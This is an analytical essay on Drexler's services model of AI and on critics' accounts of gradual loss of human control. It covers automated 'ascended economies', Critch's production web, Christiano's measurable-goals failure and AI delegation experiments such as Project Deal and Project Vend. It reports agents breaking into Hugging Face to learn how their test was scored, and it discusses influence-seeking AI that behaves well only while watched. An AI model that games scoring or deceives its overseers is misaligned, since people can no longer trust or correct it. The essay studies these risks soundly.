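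He also found language models "far from reassuring" on the question of goals. The orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligent system that cares only about translating. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing and can play almost anyone in it. With a different prompt, the model that translates a letter can play a character who plans to conquer the world, and if it controls real tools while doing so, it may do real harm. Its limits then depend partly on which character it is playing, which is a weaker protection than having no use for power.

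Drexler had argued that strong optimisation would discourage systems from using more resources than a task needed. By 2023 he had noticed that developers were making models more efficient, but that better models also attracted more use. If each use of a service takes a tenth of the resources but people use it a hundred times as much, total consumption still rises tenfold. He added that competition among AI systems could favour agent-like tendencies over time, as evolution had, and could do so much faster.

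The way language models learn also supported Drexler. They acquired most of their knowledge of the world by predicting text, without acting in the world. Several critics had thought that general intelligence might require long practice in humanlike environments, which could also produce humanlike drives. Drexler took how the models learned as evidence that strong learning does not require "striving and acting". This is less reassuring than it was in 2023, because developers now also train their agents by trial and error on long tasks. Still, broad knowledge came first and did not require a lasting goal.

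Drexler had also proposed models that predict human approval. In 2023 he reported that they existed, since any good language model can predict that people would object to being kidnapped for medical research. The July agents also had this kind of knowledge, but it did not prevent their actions.

The third expectation, that general agents would add little, was wrong about broad abilities but may still be right about open-ended goals. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, which they would hardly do if narrow tools served them as well. But these researchers are paying for agents that finish assignments. There is much less evidence that open-ended goals, the feature Drexler most wanted to avoid, make agents more useful. Assignments are getting longer, though, and a goal that lasts for months gives an agent many of the same incentives as one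 that never ends.

### Teams of models

By 2025 Drexler was arguing that events had confirmed most of his forecast. In a note at the end of *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he admits that he "had no idea" how strong and general language models could become, but maintains that "the broader picture remains intact". He argues that general intelligence can still come from coordinated services, and that developers are now building the coordination he described. One of his examples is a fairly direct case of a service that builds services. In NovelSeek, a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, several agents develop new training methods and network designs for particular scientific problems.

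Drexler hopes that coordination will also make the general model at the centre less dangerous. A coordinator with good specialists needs to know what to ask for, but does not have to be an expert in everything. Developers could filter dangerous knowledge out of its training data and let it request outside help when a job required it. But he points out that a coordinator with few abilities of its own could direct an enormous amount of AI work, and that harmless specialists could become dangerous in new combinations. Regulators who focus on the largest models might miss both risks.

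Drexler makes the case more broadly in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), which draws together two years of his essays. A "hypercapable world" is his term for one in which AI has vastly increased people's capacity to design and build things. He writes that systems with many components have become dominant and that so-called agentic workflows mostly organise work on particular tasks. AI today is a collection of models, copied across many machines and used in thousands of roles, so Drexler treats intelligence as a resource people can apply.

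This is largely accurate as a description of how people use AI, but his evidence for it is thin. To support the claim that multi-component systems have become dominant, he cites his own earlier essays and a February 2024 remark by Berkeley researchers, made around the start of the two years he is describing. More recent tests, including the 2026 comparisons of single agents with teams, found that a single agent often does as well as a team with the same resources. The fact that teams are common does not establish that dividing the work is what makes them capable.

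The makeup of a team also matters. In Biomni, the Stanford biomedical system, a general model directs specialized tools, such as databases and scientific software. In many other teams, the planner, the programmer and the reviewer are the same general model with different instructions. Drexler can count both kinds of team as pools of services, because he defines a service by the job it does. But his reasons for thinking services are safe do not apply equally to both.

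| Reason for expecting services to be safe | If one general model fills every role |
|---|---|
| Each task comes to an end | Still applies, if the software and the scoring enforce the limits |
| People can review the work between tasks | Still applies, if they are willing to wait |
| Each system knows only what its job requires | Mostly fails, because the model brings all its knowledge to every job |
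| Different systems catch each other's mistakes | Much weaker, because copies tend to make the same mistakes |

Barnett also pointed out that most important AI systems will descend from a handful of foundation models, so a fault in one could reappear throughout the economy. Suppose that any newly trained model has a 5 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault, and that an economy relies on 1,000 AI services. If developers train each one separately, about 50 will be faulty, and the other 950 can help to find them or take over their work. If all 1,000 are adapted copies of one model, and adapting it neither adds nor removes faults, the average number of faulty services is still 50, but there is a 95 per cent chance that none is faulty and a 5 per cent chance that all of them are.

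Barnett thought there might be a compensating advantage, because a government can supervise a few large developers more easily than thousands of small ones. That is plausible if the supervisors can get the information they need. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic but still could not publish most of its best evidence.

AI in 2026 looks like services in how people assign work and like general agents in what the systems can do. Companies can still follow Drexler's advice about organising work, because they can limit a task, withhold a password or require a person's approval whatever kind of model they use. But he expected specialisation to naturally produce systems that differed from one another and knew little outside their tasks. Developers now have to create those differences and gaps in knowledge on purpose, which usually has some drawback.

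### What Drexler leaves unanswered

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has followed Drexler's work for more than a decade, wrote *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* (2026) for readers who find that work difficult. He admires Drexler's resistance to imagining advanced AI as a person, and thinks that most people who dismiss the arguments have misread them. He thinks Drexler's recent essays are meant to make readers aware of what people could build, so that they can choose better, and are not quite predictions or recommendations.

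That is a fair defence of the essays against anyone who judges them purely as forecasts. But Drexler also claims that his framework "anticipated this direction", so he has to accept some blame for what it missed. The 2019 report did contain expectations about what developers would build, and its neglect of foundation models was a mistake.

Cotton-Barratt lists several questions that Drexler touches on but does not answer at length. One is when people would want agents despite having powerful alternatives. Judging by the spending on coding agents, part of the answer is that people want agents as soon as they can hand over a whole job to them. Another question is what to make of models so large that only a few companies can afford to train them, and how much this will concentrate economic power. Barnett's cost argument explains why such concentration might happen, but neither he nor Drexler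 works out what those companies could do with their position.

Cotton-Barratt also asks which effects of AI will come first, where the important choices lie, and what technical or policy work would be most valuable. The order of these effects matters a great deal for Drexler's plan to have defences ready in advance. So far AI companies have worked hard to automate their own research. This brings forward both the services that could help with defence and the agents that people might need to defend against.

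The last of Drexler's questions is how a hypercapable world might go badly wrong. He answered it most directly in his 2023 review, where he expected the main threat to come from people who were irresponsible, power-hungry or malicious. That answer does not cover harm that develops while nearly everyone involved behaves sensibly.

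## How could an economy stop serving people with no single AI in charge?

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* describes a battery company that stops serving people through a series of profitable steps. The company always existed to make money, but the people involved wanted the money for other things. Each time a machine replaces one of them, one of those purposes disappears. Alexander compares the final result to a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer territory with more resources.

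In 2016 Alexander pointed to existing early versions of most of these steps. Many industries had replaced workers with robots. The DAO, an investment fund built on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, had no managers and allocated money by its members' votes. Other groups were trying to choose investments with machine learning. If a programmer combined the two approaches, people could send in money and get more back a few years later, with no human deciding anything in between. Such a fund might outcompete ordinary ones because it would have no highly paid managers taking a share of the returns.

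Alexander describes the idea as "inspired by" the philosopher Nick Land, because he was not sure he had understood Land and was reluctant to give him either full credit or none. As Alexander reads him, Land thinks the economy acquires something like a will, and growth then replaces every other purpose. The battery story does not depend on that claim. The essay also grew out of Alexander's review of *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy where computer copies of human minds do most of the work. Alexander keeps Hanson's fast growth but removes the copied people, who would presumably still care about some of the things people care about.

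### A loop with no customers

Alexander imagines how part of an economy could keep going without selling anything to people. One company makes mining robots out of steel and sells them either for money or for steel at a low enough price. A second company uses mining robots to produce steel and sells it either for money or for cheap robots. Each can be the other's only customer, so the two could keep expanding as long as there was ore to mine, even if no one else wanted steel or robots.

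The loop grows whenever a robot produces more steel in its lifetime than it took to build. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 12 tonnes before it wears out. If all the steel goes into new robots, each generation is 1.2 times as large as the last, so a hundred robots become about 620 after ten generations and about 910,000 after fifty. If each robot produces only 9 tonnes, the hundred shrink to about 35 after ten generations.

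John von Neumann studied this kind of growth in a paper published in German in 1937. His model describes an economy as a list of production processes, each of which turns some goods into others. The economy's growth factor is the largest number α for which some mix of processes makes at least α times as much of every good as it uses up. In the steel example, α is 12/10, or 1.2. Households appear only as an input. The model counts workers' food and housing as goods that production uses up, like fuel, and everything left over goes back into production.

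Now suppose that each robot needs a human supervisor, whose food and housing cost as much as 1 tonne of steel. The growth factor falls to 12/11, or about 1.09. Replacing the supervisor with software that costs almost nothing brings it back to 1.2. Von Neumann simplified the economy to make the mathematics manageable, not to recommend that people live like this. But his model shows that an economy can grow as fast as possible without making anything for people to enjoy.

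Real robots also need chips, electricity, spare parts and land. In the example, the loop has 2 tonnes of steel to spare for each robot, so it can grow only if everything it buys from outside costs less than that steel sells for. It has to sell the steel to buy those things, and as long as the buyers are people, or firms that supply people, it still does something useful for people. That connection weakens as more of the suppliers become automated and trade mainly with one another. Alexander admits that the real economy is far more complicated than his two companies, and that he doesn't know whether a whole economy could form such a loop.

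A production loop that makes everything it needs could keep running even if it served nobody. It would not burst like a financial bubble, which depends on new buyers who hope to resell at a higher price. It would stop when it ran out of ore or power, or when somebody with enough authority shut it down.

### Why companies might keep serving people

Alexander himself raises two objections to this scenario. If we start from a world with people and no companies, the first companies have to sell something to people. Later companies can sell to those companies, but every chain of customers still ends with a person, because nobody has a reason to pay for a loop of companies that serves no one. Similarly, people have to invest in the first companies, so even if companies own other companies, people should be the ultimate shareholders. Alexander adds "is this right?" to the second argument, and it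 is also unclear whether ownership would keep people in control.

One of his readers, Graeme, argued in the comments that nobody can automate consumers away, because there are seven billion of them. The economy can also change only as fast as people put machines in charge of things, which gives them time to choose something else. This is a good objection to a sudden change but is less convincing against a slow one, since people can remain customers while a growing part of the economy sells them nothing.

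On Alexander's account, then, a closed loop would have to start by accident. He mentions two pricing programs that accidentally raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. If one program always charges 27 per cent more than its rival, and the rival always charges 0.2 per cent less than the first, a $100 book passes $20 million after about 52 rounds. However, raising a price on a website uses almost no resources, and a seller who notices the error can correct it in a minute. A loop of mines and factories would need land, permits and a great deal of equipment before it could run by itself, so people would have many more chances to notice it.

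Alexander also considers loops that someone starts on purpose. A rich philanthropist might set up an automated charity that supports mathematical research for ever. If the charity held 0.1 per cent of the world's money, about 0.1 per cent of the economy would serve mathematics for its own sake, and people would still direct the rest. That seems harmless as long as the charity's share stays small.

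### Small errors in a long chain

Alexander worries more about a gradual accident. There might be a hundred layers of companies between a person and the firm that digs up the raw materials. If each layer does something slightly different from what the one before it wanted, the hundredth could end up far from what the person wanted. His example from the human economy is a plan to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, where traders could exploit the time light takes to carry prices between the two cities. He was not sure whose needs that served.

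As an illustration, suppose that each layer preserves a fixed share of the purpose it receives from the layer before.

| Number of layers | Purpose left if each keeps 99% | Purpose left if each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |

If each layer preserves 99 per cent of the purpose passed to it, about 37 per cent of the original purpose remains after 100 layers (0.99^100), compared with about 0.6 per cent if each layer preserves 95 per cent (0.95^100). Small differences in how faithful each layer is therefore have a large effect over a long chain.

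A purpose can get lost as orders pass from one company to the next. A family wants a safe, affordable car that does no serious harm to anyone. The car company asks its supplier for batteries with a certain range, price and rate of fires. The battery company orders lithium of a certain purity, and the mining company tells its managers how many tonnes to dig each day. The family would have minded if the mine ruined a village's water supply, but none of the orders included that concern.

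The table is too pessimistic about faults that customers can see. If the batteries catch fire, families stop buying the cars, and the suppliers up the chain lose sales too. Today's supply chains are long, and they still produce cars that people want. Errors can also cancel out, and people can correct them along the way. If somebody checked every tenth layer against the original purpose and corrected any drift, the loss would never exceed about 10 per cent in the first column or 40 per cent in the second. Drift is most likely to build up in things that the final customer can't see or doesn't pay for. It gets worse if the final customer is another machine, because then no family can respond by refusing to buy.

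Companies could use AI to do the checking, but copies of one foundation model tend to miss the same errors. *Scaling sameness*, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, warns that a person watching may be unable to tell this kind of shared mistake from genuine agreement. A hundred approvals along the chain may therefore provide little more assurance than one.

### Could governments still regulate automated companies?

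Alexander thinks the ascended economy might begin very well. Governments or charities could give every citizen some shares, and everyone would become rich. The economy might grow so much faster than the population that companies ran out of sensible things to do for people. He imagines companies fetching glacier water from Pluto for customers who can't think of anything better to buy.

Alexander's longer-term worry is about regulation. Companies already pollute, influence their regulators and sue their critics when it pays, and governments restrain them with rules that they try to get round. Replacing the managers with machines removes whatever conscience the managers had, unless somebody can program an adequate substitute. If Brazil banned paving over the Amazon, the ban would have to hold against an automated company whose only goal was making money, and which might be far better at finding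 loopholes than the lawyers who wrote the ban. Alexander concludes that the political problem of controlling companies would become the technical problem of giving AI the right goals.

Alexander also thinks some of these companies would be almost impossible to shut down. His example is a ride-hailing app with no offices or staff, which takes payment in Bitcoin and pays a small bounty to anyone who provides the computing power to run it. A government could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep running. Alexander says the government would have to arrest every driver and passenger to shut it down. That overstates the difficulty, since the government would only have to make driving for the app too risky for most drivers. A company that also automated the driving and could operate from many countries would be harder to shut down.

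Alexander expected superintelligence to arrive too suddenly for any of this to happen, and thought the real future would be much stranger. But he thought that if AI reached human level without a sudden explosion, and growth was fast, we would end up with something like the ascended economy. He saw one advantage in that outcome, since people could watch the danger approaching.

### Goals that are easy to measure

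Alexander's companies stop serving people partly because the people leave. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described how things could go wrong even while everyone is still there and companies are still trying to please them. *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that AI will make us much better at achieving goals we can measure quickly, without making us equally good at achieving the rest. For example, to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try a thousand messages and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because you can't quickly test whether you succeeded.

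Crime is another of Christiano's examples. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, victims report 600 of them, and the police have ten teams. A team on patrol prevents 10 burglaries, and so about 6 reports. A team that makes reporting slow and unpleasant prevents 30 reports. If all ten teams patrol, the city has 900 burglaries and 540 reports. If all ten discourage reporting, it still has 1,000 burglaries but only 300 reports. If officials judge an AI system by reported crime, it scores better with the second policy. A police chief could also discover this policy, but might be ashamed to use it and could not test thousands of policies to find others like it.

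Christiano expects the same thing to happen across society. Companies will pursue profit, at first mostly by making things people want and eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors will own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers learn to make them feel they have succeeded. Politicians will pass laws that seem to solve problems. For a while, people will notice these problems and choose better measures. Later, the system will become too complicated to correct without AI, and people will have to judge that AI by some measure too.

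There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano thinks people really will get richer for some time, and that the early stages will look much like ordinary lobbying and corruption. Countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. In a later interview (Filan and Christiano 2021), he said it would be hard to go back, and compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees who do nearly all the work. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would oppose the change.

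This may not happen. People have long lived with bad measures, and often replace them once the damage is obvious. Language models can also do some of the things Christiano considers hard, such as explaining both sides of an argument. But knowing what would help someone is different from being trained to do it, and companies still train AI largely on what they can score. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, mainly to find out how their test was scored, are a small example of the problem. Christiano also presents his story as what happens if researchers fail to make AI that really tries to do what its users intend.

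In his review on Slate Star Codex Abridged, Alexander connects this worry to Drexler's model. It is easy to tell an AI service to get more clicks on a website, but much harder to tell it to give readers something of value. AI services could therefore empower people who want clicks much more than people who want to live well. Drexler does not discuss this in his report, but Alexander thinks it fits the kind of thing Drexler was concerned about. The problem affects services in particular because a company has to specify a bounded task before it can order one, and tasks with numerical targets are the easiest to specify.

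### When organisations seek power

Some patterns of behaviour spread because they are good at gaining influence. Christiano gives corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as examples. Training could accidentally produce AI systems that seek influence, because such systems have a good reason to do their jobs well while people are watching. He isn't sure how often that would happen, because developers improve systems gradually and might get ones that roughly do the right thing before any are clever enough to fake it.

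Christiano's worry also applies to an economy of many interacting AI systems, which could select for whatever gains influence, whether through computerised training or through engineers adjusting an automated company until it performs better. He accepts that building AI from separate parts, as Drexler recommends, may help, since people can understand the parts and keep more control over them. But once influence-seeking systems exist, he thinks a messy economy gives them more opportunities to expand. They might behave well until a war or a natural disaster caused so many automated systems to fail at once that people could not recover control. Or people might lose control without any obvious disaster, and military leaders might one day give an order that had no effect.

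Drexler argues that seeking power would only get in the way of an AI service, but he comes close to this worry when he adds that organisations that use services would naturally pursue power and resources "hotly". A company could ask one service to find competitors it could buy, another to write to politicians, and a third to draft contracts that customers will find hard to leave. Each task has a definite end, but a company that always wants to grow can order the next set as soon as the first is done.

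In biology, a tropism is a movement such as a plant's growth toward light. Drexler uses the word for a tendency that appears in a whole system although nobody planned it. He explains how each of Bostrom's five convergent instrumental goals could arise this way.

| Convergent goal | How it can arise without a plan |
|---|---|
| Staying in existence | People keep software that is useful and scrap software that isn't |
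| Keeping the same goals | Security services protect systems from tampering, though owners can still replace them |
| Becoming more intelligent | Many separate research tasks lead to better AI |
| Improving technology | Competition drives many bounded research projects |
| Gaining resources | Systems earn resources by being useful, or get them through theft or fraud |

Drexler is right that none of this makes the economy a single agent. He also says it would be circular to argue that such a system would turn itself into an agent to pursue these goals, since it would already have to be one. But a tropism can do harm even if the system has no will. The tendency in the first row of the table is reassuring as long as customers and voters decide what is useful. If other automated companies decide, the same tendency preserves whatever is useful to them.

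Drexler worries about money-maximising agents, the kind of system that fits his model worst, and thinks it possible, or even likely, that people will build them. In a passage mostly about machine translation, he also warns that unconstrained profit maximisation by "autonomous corporations" could create enormous risks. This scenario is very close to Alexander's ascended economy. Drexler does not develop the point, and the research he asks for on stable systems would help engineers but would not help a government decide what to do about a profitable company.

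### The production web

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, tells a more detailed story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He credits Alexander with the term "ascended economy". In Critch's story, managers start using software that helps them make more profitable decisions. They find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities, because they can agree deals faster. Others learn to make almost anything with robots. Together they form what Critch calls a "production web", which can run without anything from outside, and the remaining workers leave with generous retirement packages.

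For a while, people get many goods at very low prices. The companies stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow, so regulators can no longer trace the money. Courts struggle to identify any harm because they judge competition cases mostly by whether consumers pay too much. Board members begin to wonder whether the companies serve people or only keep them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. In the end, industry uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

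Critch retells the story with some events changed. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract more of the companies, and those countries' economies boom. The stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance. All the versions end the same way because competition to produce more drives each of them.

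Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If you distract one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to stop one person. Critch therefore thinks that fixing or shutting down individual AI systems may not be enough, and that people also have to reduce the pressure to compete or find ways for companies to cooperate.

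The early part of the story is quite believable, since it mostly describes companies buying software that saves them money. The last part is harder to accept, because running short of oxygen is an obvious problem, and Critch says less about why nobody acts even then than about why nobody acts earlier.

### Would loyal AI prevent this?

Christiano made a version of that objection in the discussion that followed. He agreed that automated companies would compete, trade quickly and reinvest most of their income. But he argued that if each company's AI were really loyal to the people it worked for, it would explain to the board what was happening as things got worse and ask for their help to stop it. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity for the factories. Christiano concluded that the companies in Critch's story must be using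 AI that is not loyal at all, in which case making AI loyal is the main problem to solve.

Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost too little to decide the competition. He estimated that if most of the economy saved 99 per cent of its income and one group saved only 95 per cent, that group's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold, leaving the group about 5,000 times richer than when it started. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the loss is nearer a third, which strengthens his argument. Another participant pointed out that a few powerful governments could force everyone to slow down, and that loyal AI advisers would warn those governments' leaders that they would die otherwise.

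Critch objected to treating loyalty as something an AI either has or lacks. Real systems will be loyal to varying degrees, and small failings can add up. He noted that multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, while doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. The chain of a hundred companies relies on the same arithmetic and has the same weakness, because a loyal system should report an error when it finds one, though it is uncertain whether it would find enough of them.

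Even an AI that faithfully follows a company's goals might not serve its shareholders. Someone else in the discussion observed that a company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, or by destroying a rival in which they also own shares. Suppose you own 1 per cent of each company, and the first gains $10 million by wiping out the second, which was worth $50 million. You gain $100,000 but lose $500,000. Christiano's reply therefore works best if the AI is loyal to people and not just to the companies they own.

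Christiano did not think the market would automatically provide that kind of loyalty. He expected many customers to be reasonably happy with AI that seems to do a good job, keeps the board content and passes every inspection people can carry out. This is another case of his worry about goals that are easy to measure. Critch expected boards to cause trouble too. A board might at first meet its automated chief executive regularly, then decide that the meetings made the company too slow and tell the executive to carry on without them. Every board would wish the others would stop doing this. Christiano answered that an AI that drifts away from what you want whenever you stop checking was never loyal.

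## Would competition make people hand over their decisions?

In Critch's story, company boards stop meeting their automated chief executives because the meetings slow the companies down. Drexler had argued in his 2019 report that leaders would have little reason to do this. He expected competition to make people leave fast decisions to AI, but not slower, more important ones.

### Tactics and strategy

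Drexler concedes that if an AI system decides better than a person, taking speed and quality together, people who insist on deciding for themselves will lose to competitors who let the system decide. His examples, which he calls tactical decisions, are steering vehicles, launching defensive missiles and high-frequency trading.

Strategic decisions guide what people do over months or years. Taking longer over them usually does little harm, mistakes are more serious, and it may not be clear what would count as success. A strategy chosen slowly can still allow a fast response. American planners have revised their country's nuclear strategy over decades, and it allows for an overwhelming counterattack at short notice.

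Drexler then argues that leaders can benefit from an AI system's judgement without giving up their own. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. In an emergency, the person could skim the options and choose by gut feeling, or could rely on a strategy they had approved in advance that leaves room for extraordinary events. Drexler thinks events will rarely require an entirely new strategy faster than any human could choose one.

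Drexler concludes that senior people will keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them. Handing over increasingly important decisions brings growing risks and shrinking benefits, unless they are very confident that AI will choose as they would want.

This convincingly describes how a president might handle nuclear strategy, where decisions are rare and everyone knows they are important. But much of what an organisation does comes from small decisions that nobody treats as strategic.

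### When small decisions add up

Suppose a retailer lets software choose its suppliers, and each week the software moves 1 per cent of the remaining orders from older suppliers to automated ones that deliver faster. No single week's change is large enough to bring to the board. After a year, about 41 per cent of the orders have moved (1 − 0.99^52), and after three years about 79 per cent, though the board never decided to depend on automated suppliers. The board could review the total every year, and Drexler expects leaders to keep revising their strategies. But if the old suppliers have closed by the time the board notices, it can't simply reverse the change.

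Fast decisions can also interact to cause harm within minutes. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of the loss within about twenty. US regulators found that an investment company had used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program would increase its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if no more investors wanted to buy.

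People had chosen to use each of these programs without intending a crash. That weakens Drexler's assumption that leaders can leave tactics to machines and still control the overall result. The episode supports his point about fast responses better, because an automatic five-second pause in futures trading, which people had set up in advance, helped stop the fall. There is some disagreement about how much blame the high-frequency traders deserve, since they may have helped prices recover.

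The other side's software can determine whether a decision needs to be fast. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI assistants buy for consumers from AI agents that represent businesses. The top models came close to the best possible outcome when the search for sellers worked ideally, but results got much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

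In a market like that, a hotel whose manager takes an hour to approve a good offer will lose customers to one whose software immediately sends a worse offer. The pricing decision has become tactical only because the customers' assistants don't wait for slower offers. Developers may be able to correct this flaw, and the market was only a simulation. But the simulation shows that competition can reward speed even where quality ought to matter more.

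### Choosing from a menu

Drexler prefers a menu of options to a single recommendation because one score may not capture what people want. He suggests using Pareto criteria, which remove an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose a company can build a factory that costs $10 million and employs 200 people, one that costs $12 million and employs 300, or one that costs $13 million and employs 250. The third drops out because the second is cheaper and employs more people. The AI system can leave the company to choose between the other two based on how much it cares about jobs.

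A complicated project might have 20 plans that pass this test, while a busy chief executive wants to see only three. There are 1,140 ways to pick three plans from 20, so the system that prepares the shortlist has far more influence over the result than the person who chooses from it. If the shortlist leaves out every plan that would keep the old factory open, the chief executive may never learn that such a plan existed.

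The chief executive also has to tell good plans from bad ones. Suppose the three plans would earn $100 million, $90 million and $80 million, and the AI system can predict this but she can't. If she picks at random, the company will earn $90 million on average, while a rival that lets its AI choose will earn $100 million. Her choice is useful only if she has information the system lacks, such as what the company's owners want. Drexler's argument is therefore stronger for a government, whose aims are hard to write down, than for a company whose owners mainly want profit.

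Drexler would score advice by how well things would go if the client followed it. This would help keep the descriptions of the options honest. Suppose a plan is worth 100 points if the client follows it and nothing otherwise. An honest description persuades the client half the time, and a flattering one nine times out of ten. If developers score an adviser by actual results, the honest description earns 50 points on average and the flattering one earns 90. Under Drexler's method, both earn 100, so there is no reward for flattery.

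However, Drexler admits that competition could bring the reward back if developers measure success by how much people want an adviser's output. The most appealing advice will often be harmful, much as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. This concession is serious because it means competition could affect which options leaders see, even if they always make the final choice.

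Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI system serves them less well. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then negotiated for them in an office marketplace. Nobody had to approve the deals. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

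The researchers also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a large difference given the median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, with the same buyer and the same seller both times.

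The employees hardly noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to Opus about 17 per cent of the time. Some people may have just liked the things Haiku bought, and people would probably be more careful with larger sums. Even so, the result counts against the assumption that people can judge what AI offers them, since these people worked at an AI company and saw the results side by side.

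A recommendation is much easier to review when people can check the facts behind it. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by having it run small businesses, put a Claude-based manager called Luna in charge of a San Francisco shop. In August 2026, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), people reviewed the decision and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) adds that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. A plan to reorganise the whole shop would be much harder to judge than an attendance record.

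### Would companies that skip review win?

A review takes up a larger share of a project's time when the rest of the work is faster. Suppose a company needs 50 weeks to design and launch a product, and its directors spend another two weeks reviewing the plan. The review takes about 4 per cent of the total time. If AI cuts the other work to two weeks, the same review takes half the total, and a rival that skips it can launch twice as many products. Drexler is right that quality matters more than speed in a strategy that takes years to carry out, but AI may make such strategies less common.

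Drexler partly addresses this worry by distinguishing three ways people can be involved in automated AI research. Participation means doing some of the work, which can cause delays. Guidance means setting goals and assessing results, and monitoring means watching for problems so that someone can intervene. People could stop participating but still guide and monitor the research without slowing it down.

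But this argument covers only basic research, where a new training method affects nobody until someone uses it, so a monitor might spot a bad result in time. Most of what companies do affects people directly, and a monitor could easily be too late to stop a company signing a bad contract.

So far, removing people has not given small businesses much of an advantage. In 2025, a version of Claude called Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money, and Anthropic concluded in its first report, *Project Vend*, that it would not hire Claudius. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop had newer models and better tools, and it largely stopped having weeks when it lost money. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before replying to a customer. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes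 were more realistic. This supports Drexler's view that a slower decision can be better for business.

Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thought the two systems shared many weaknesses because they ran on the same underlying model. When an employee suggested agreeing a price for onions to be delivered months later, both were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that an American law of 1958 bans trading in onion futures. An AI reviewer may therefore be a poor replacement for a human one, even if it saves time.

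Andon Labs, which helped run the shop, also gave an AI agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in roughly its first month the café made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Some of that paid for setting up the business, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu needed. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still losing money in November. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many days running the AI model cost at least as much as the café earned in sales.

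A business that kept people in charge would have had little to fear from either of these competitors. But this is only weak support for Drexler, who is asking what will happen when AI makes excellent decisions. Owners have good reason to supervise Mona because of its obvious mistakes, and they will have less reason as the mistakes become rarer. The office shop improved a great deal within a year. Both experiments were also in small shops, where much of the work is physical, and AI may do better at running a business that mainly produces software.

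### The economics of delegation

People would have a reason to stop delegating to AI systems if more capable systems usually left them worse off. Economists study a similar question, the principal-agent problem, in which a principal hires an agent who has different interests and whose work the principal can't fully observe.

For example, suppose working hard costs an agent the equivalent of $10. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and can pay a bonus for success but can't fine the agent for failure. If hard work raises the chance of success from s to w, the agent will work only if the bonus b satisfies:

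w × b − 10 ≥ s × b, so b ≥ 10 / (w − s)

| | Chance of success with hard work | Chance without it | Smallest bonus that works | Average pay | Pay beyond the $10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort matters a lot | 80% | 40% | $25 | $20 | $10 |
| Luck matters more | 60% | 40% | $50 | $30 | $20 |

Economists call the last column an agency rent. It would disappear if the principal could watch the agent and pay $10 only for hard work. An AI system may not be motivated by money, but it could take a rent in another form, such as computing time for its own purposes.

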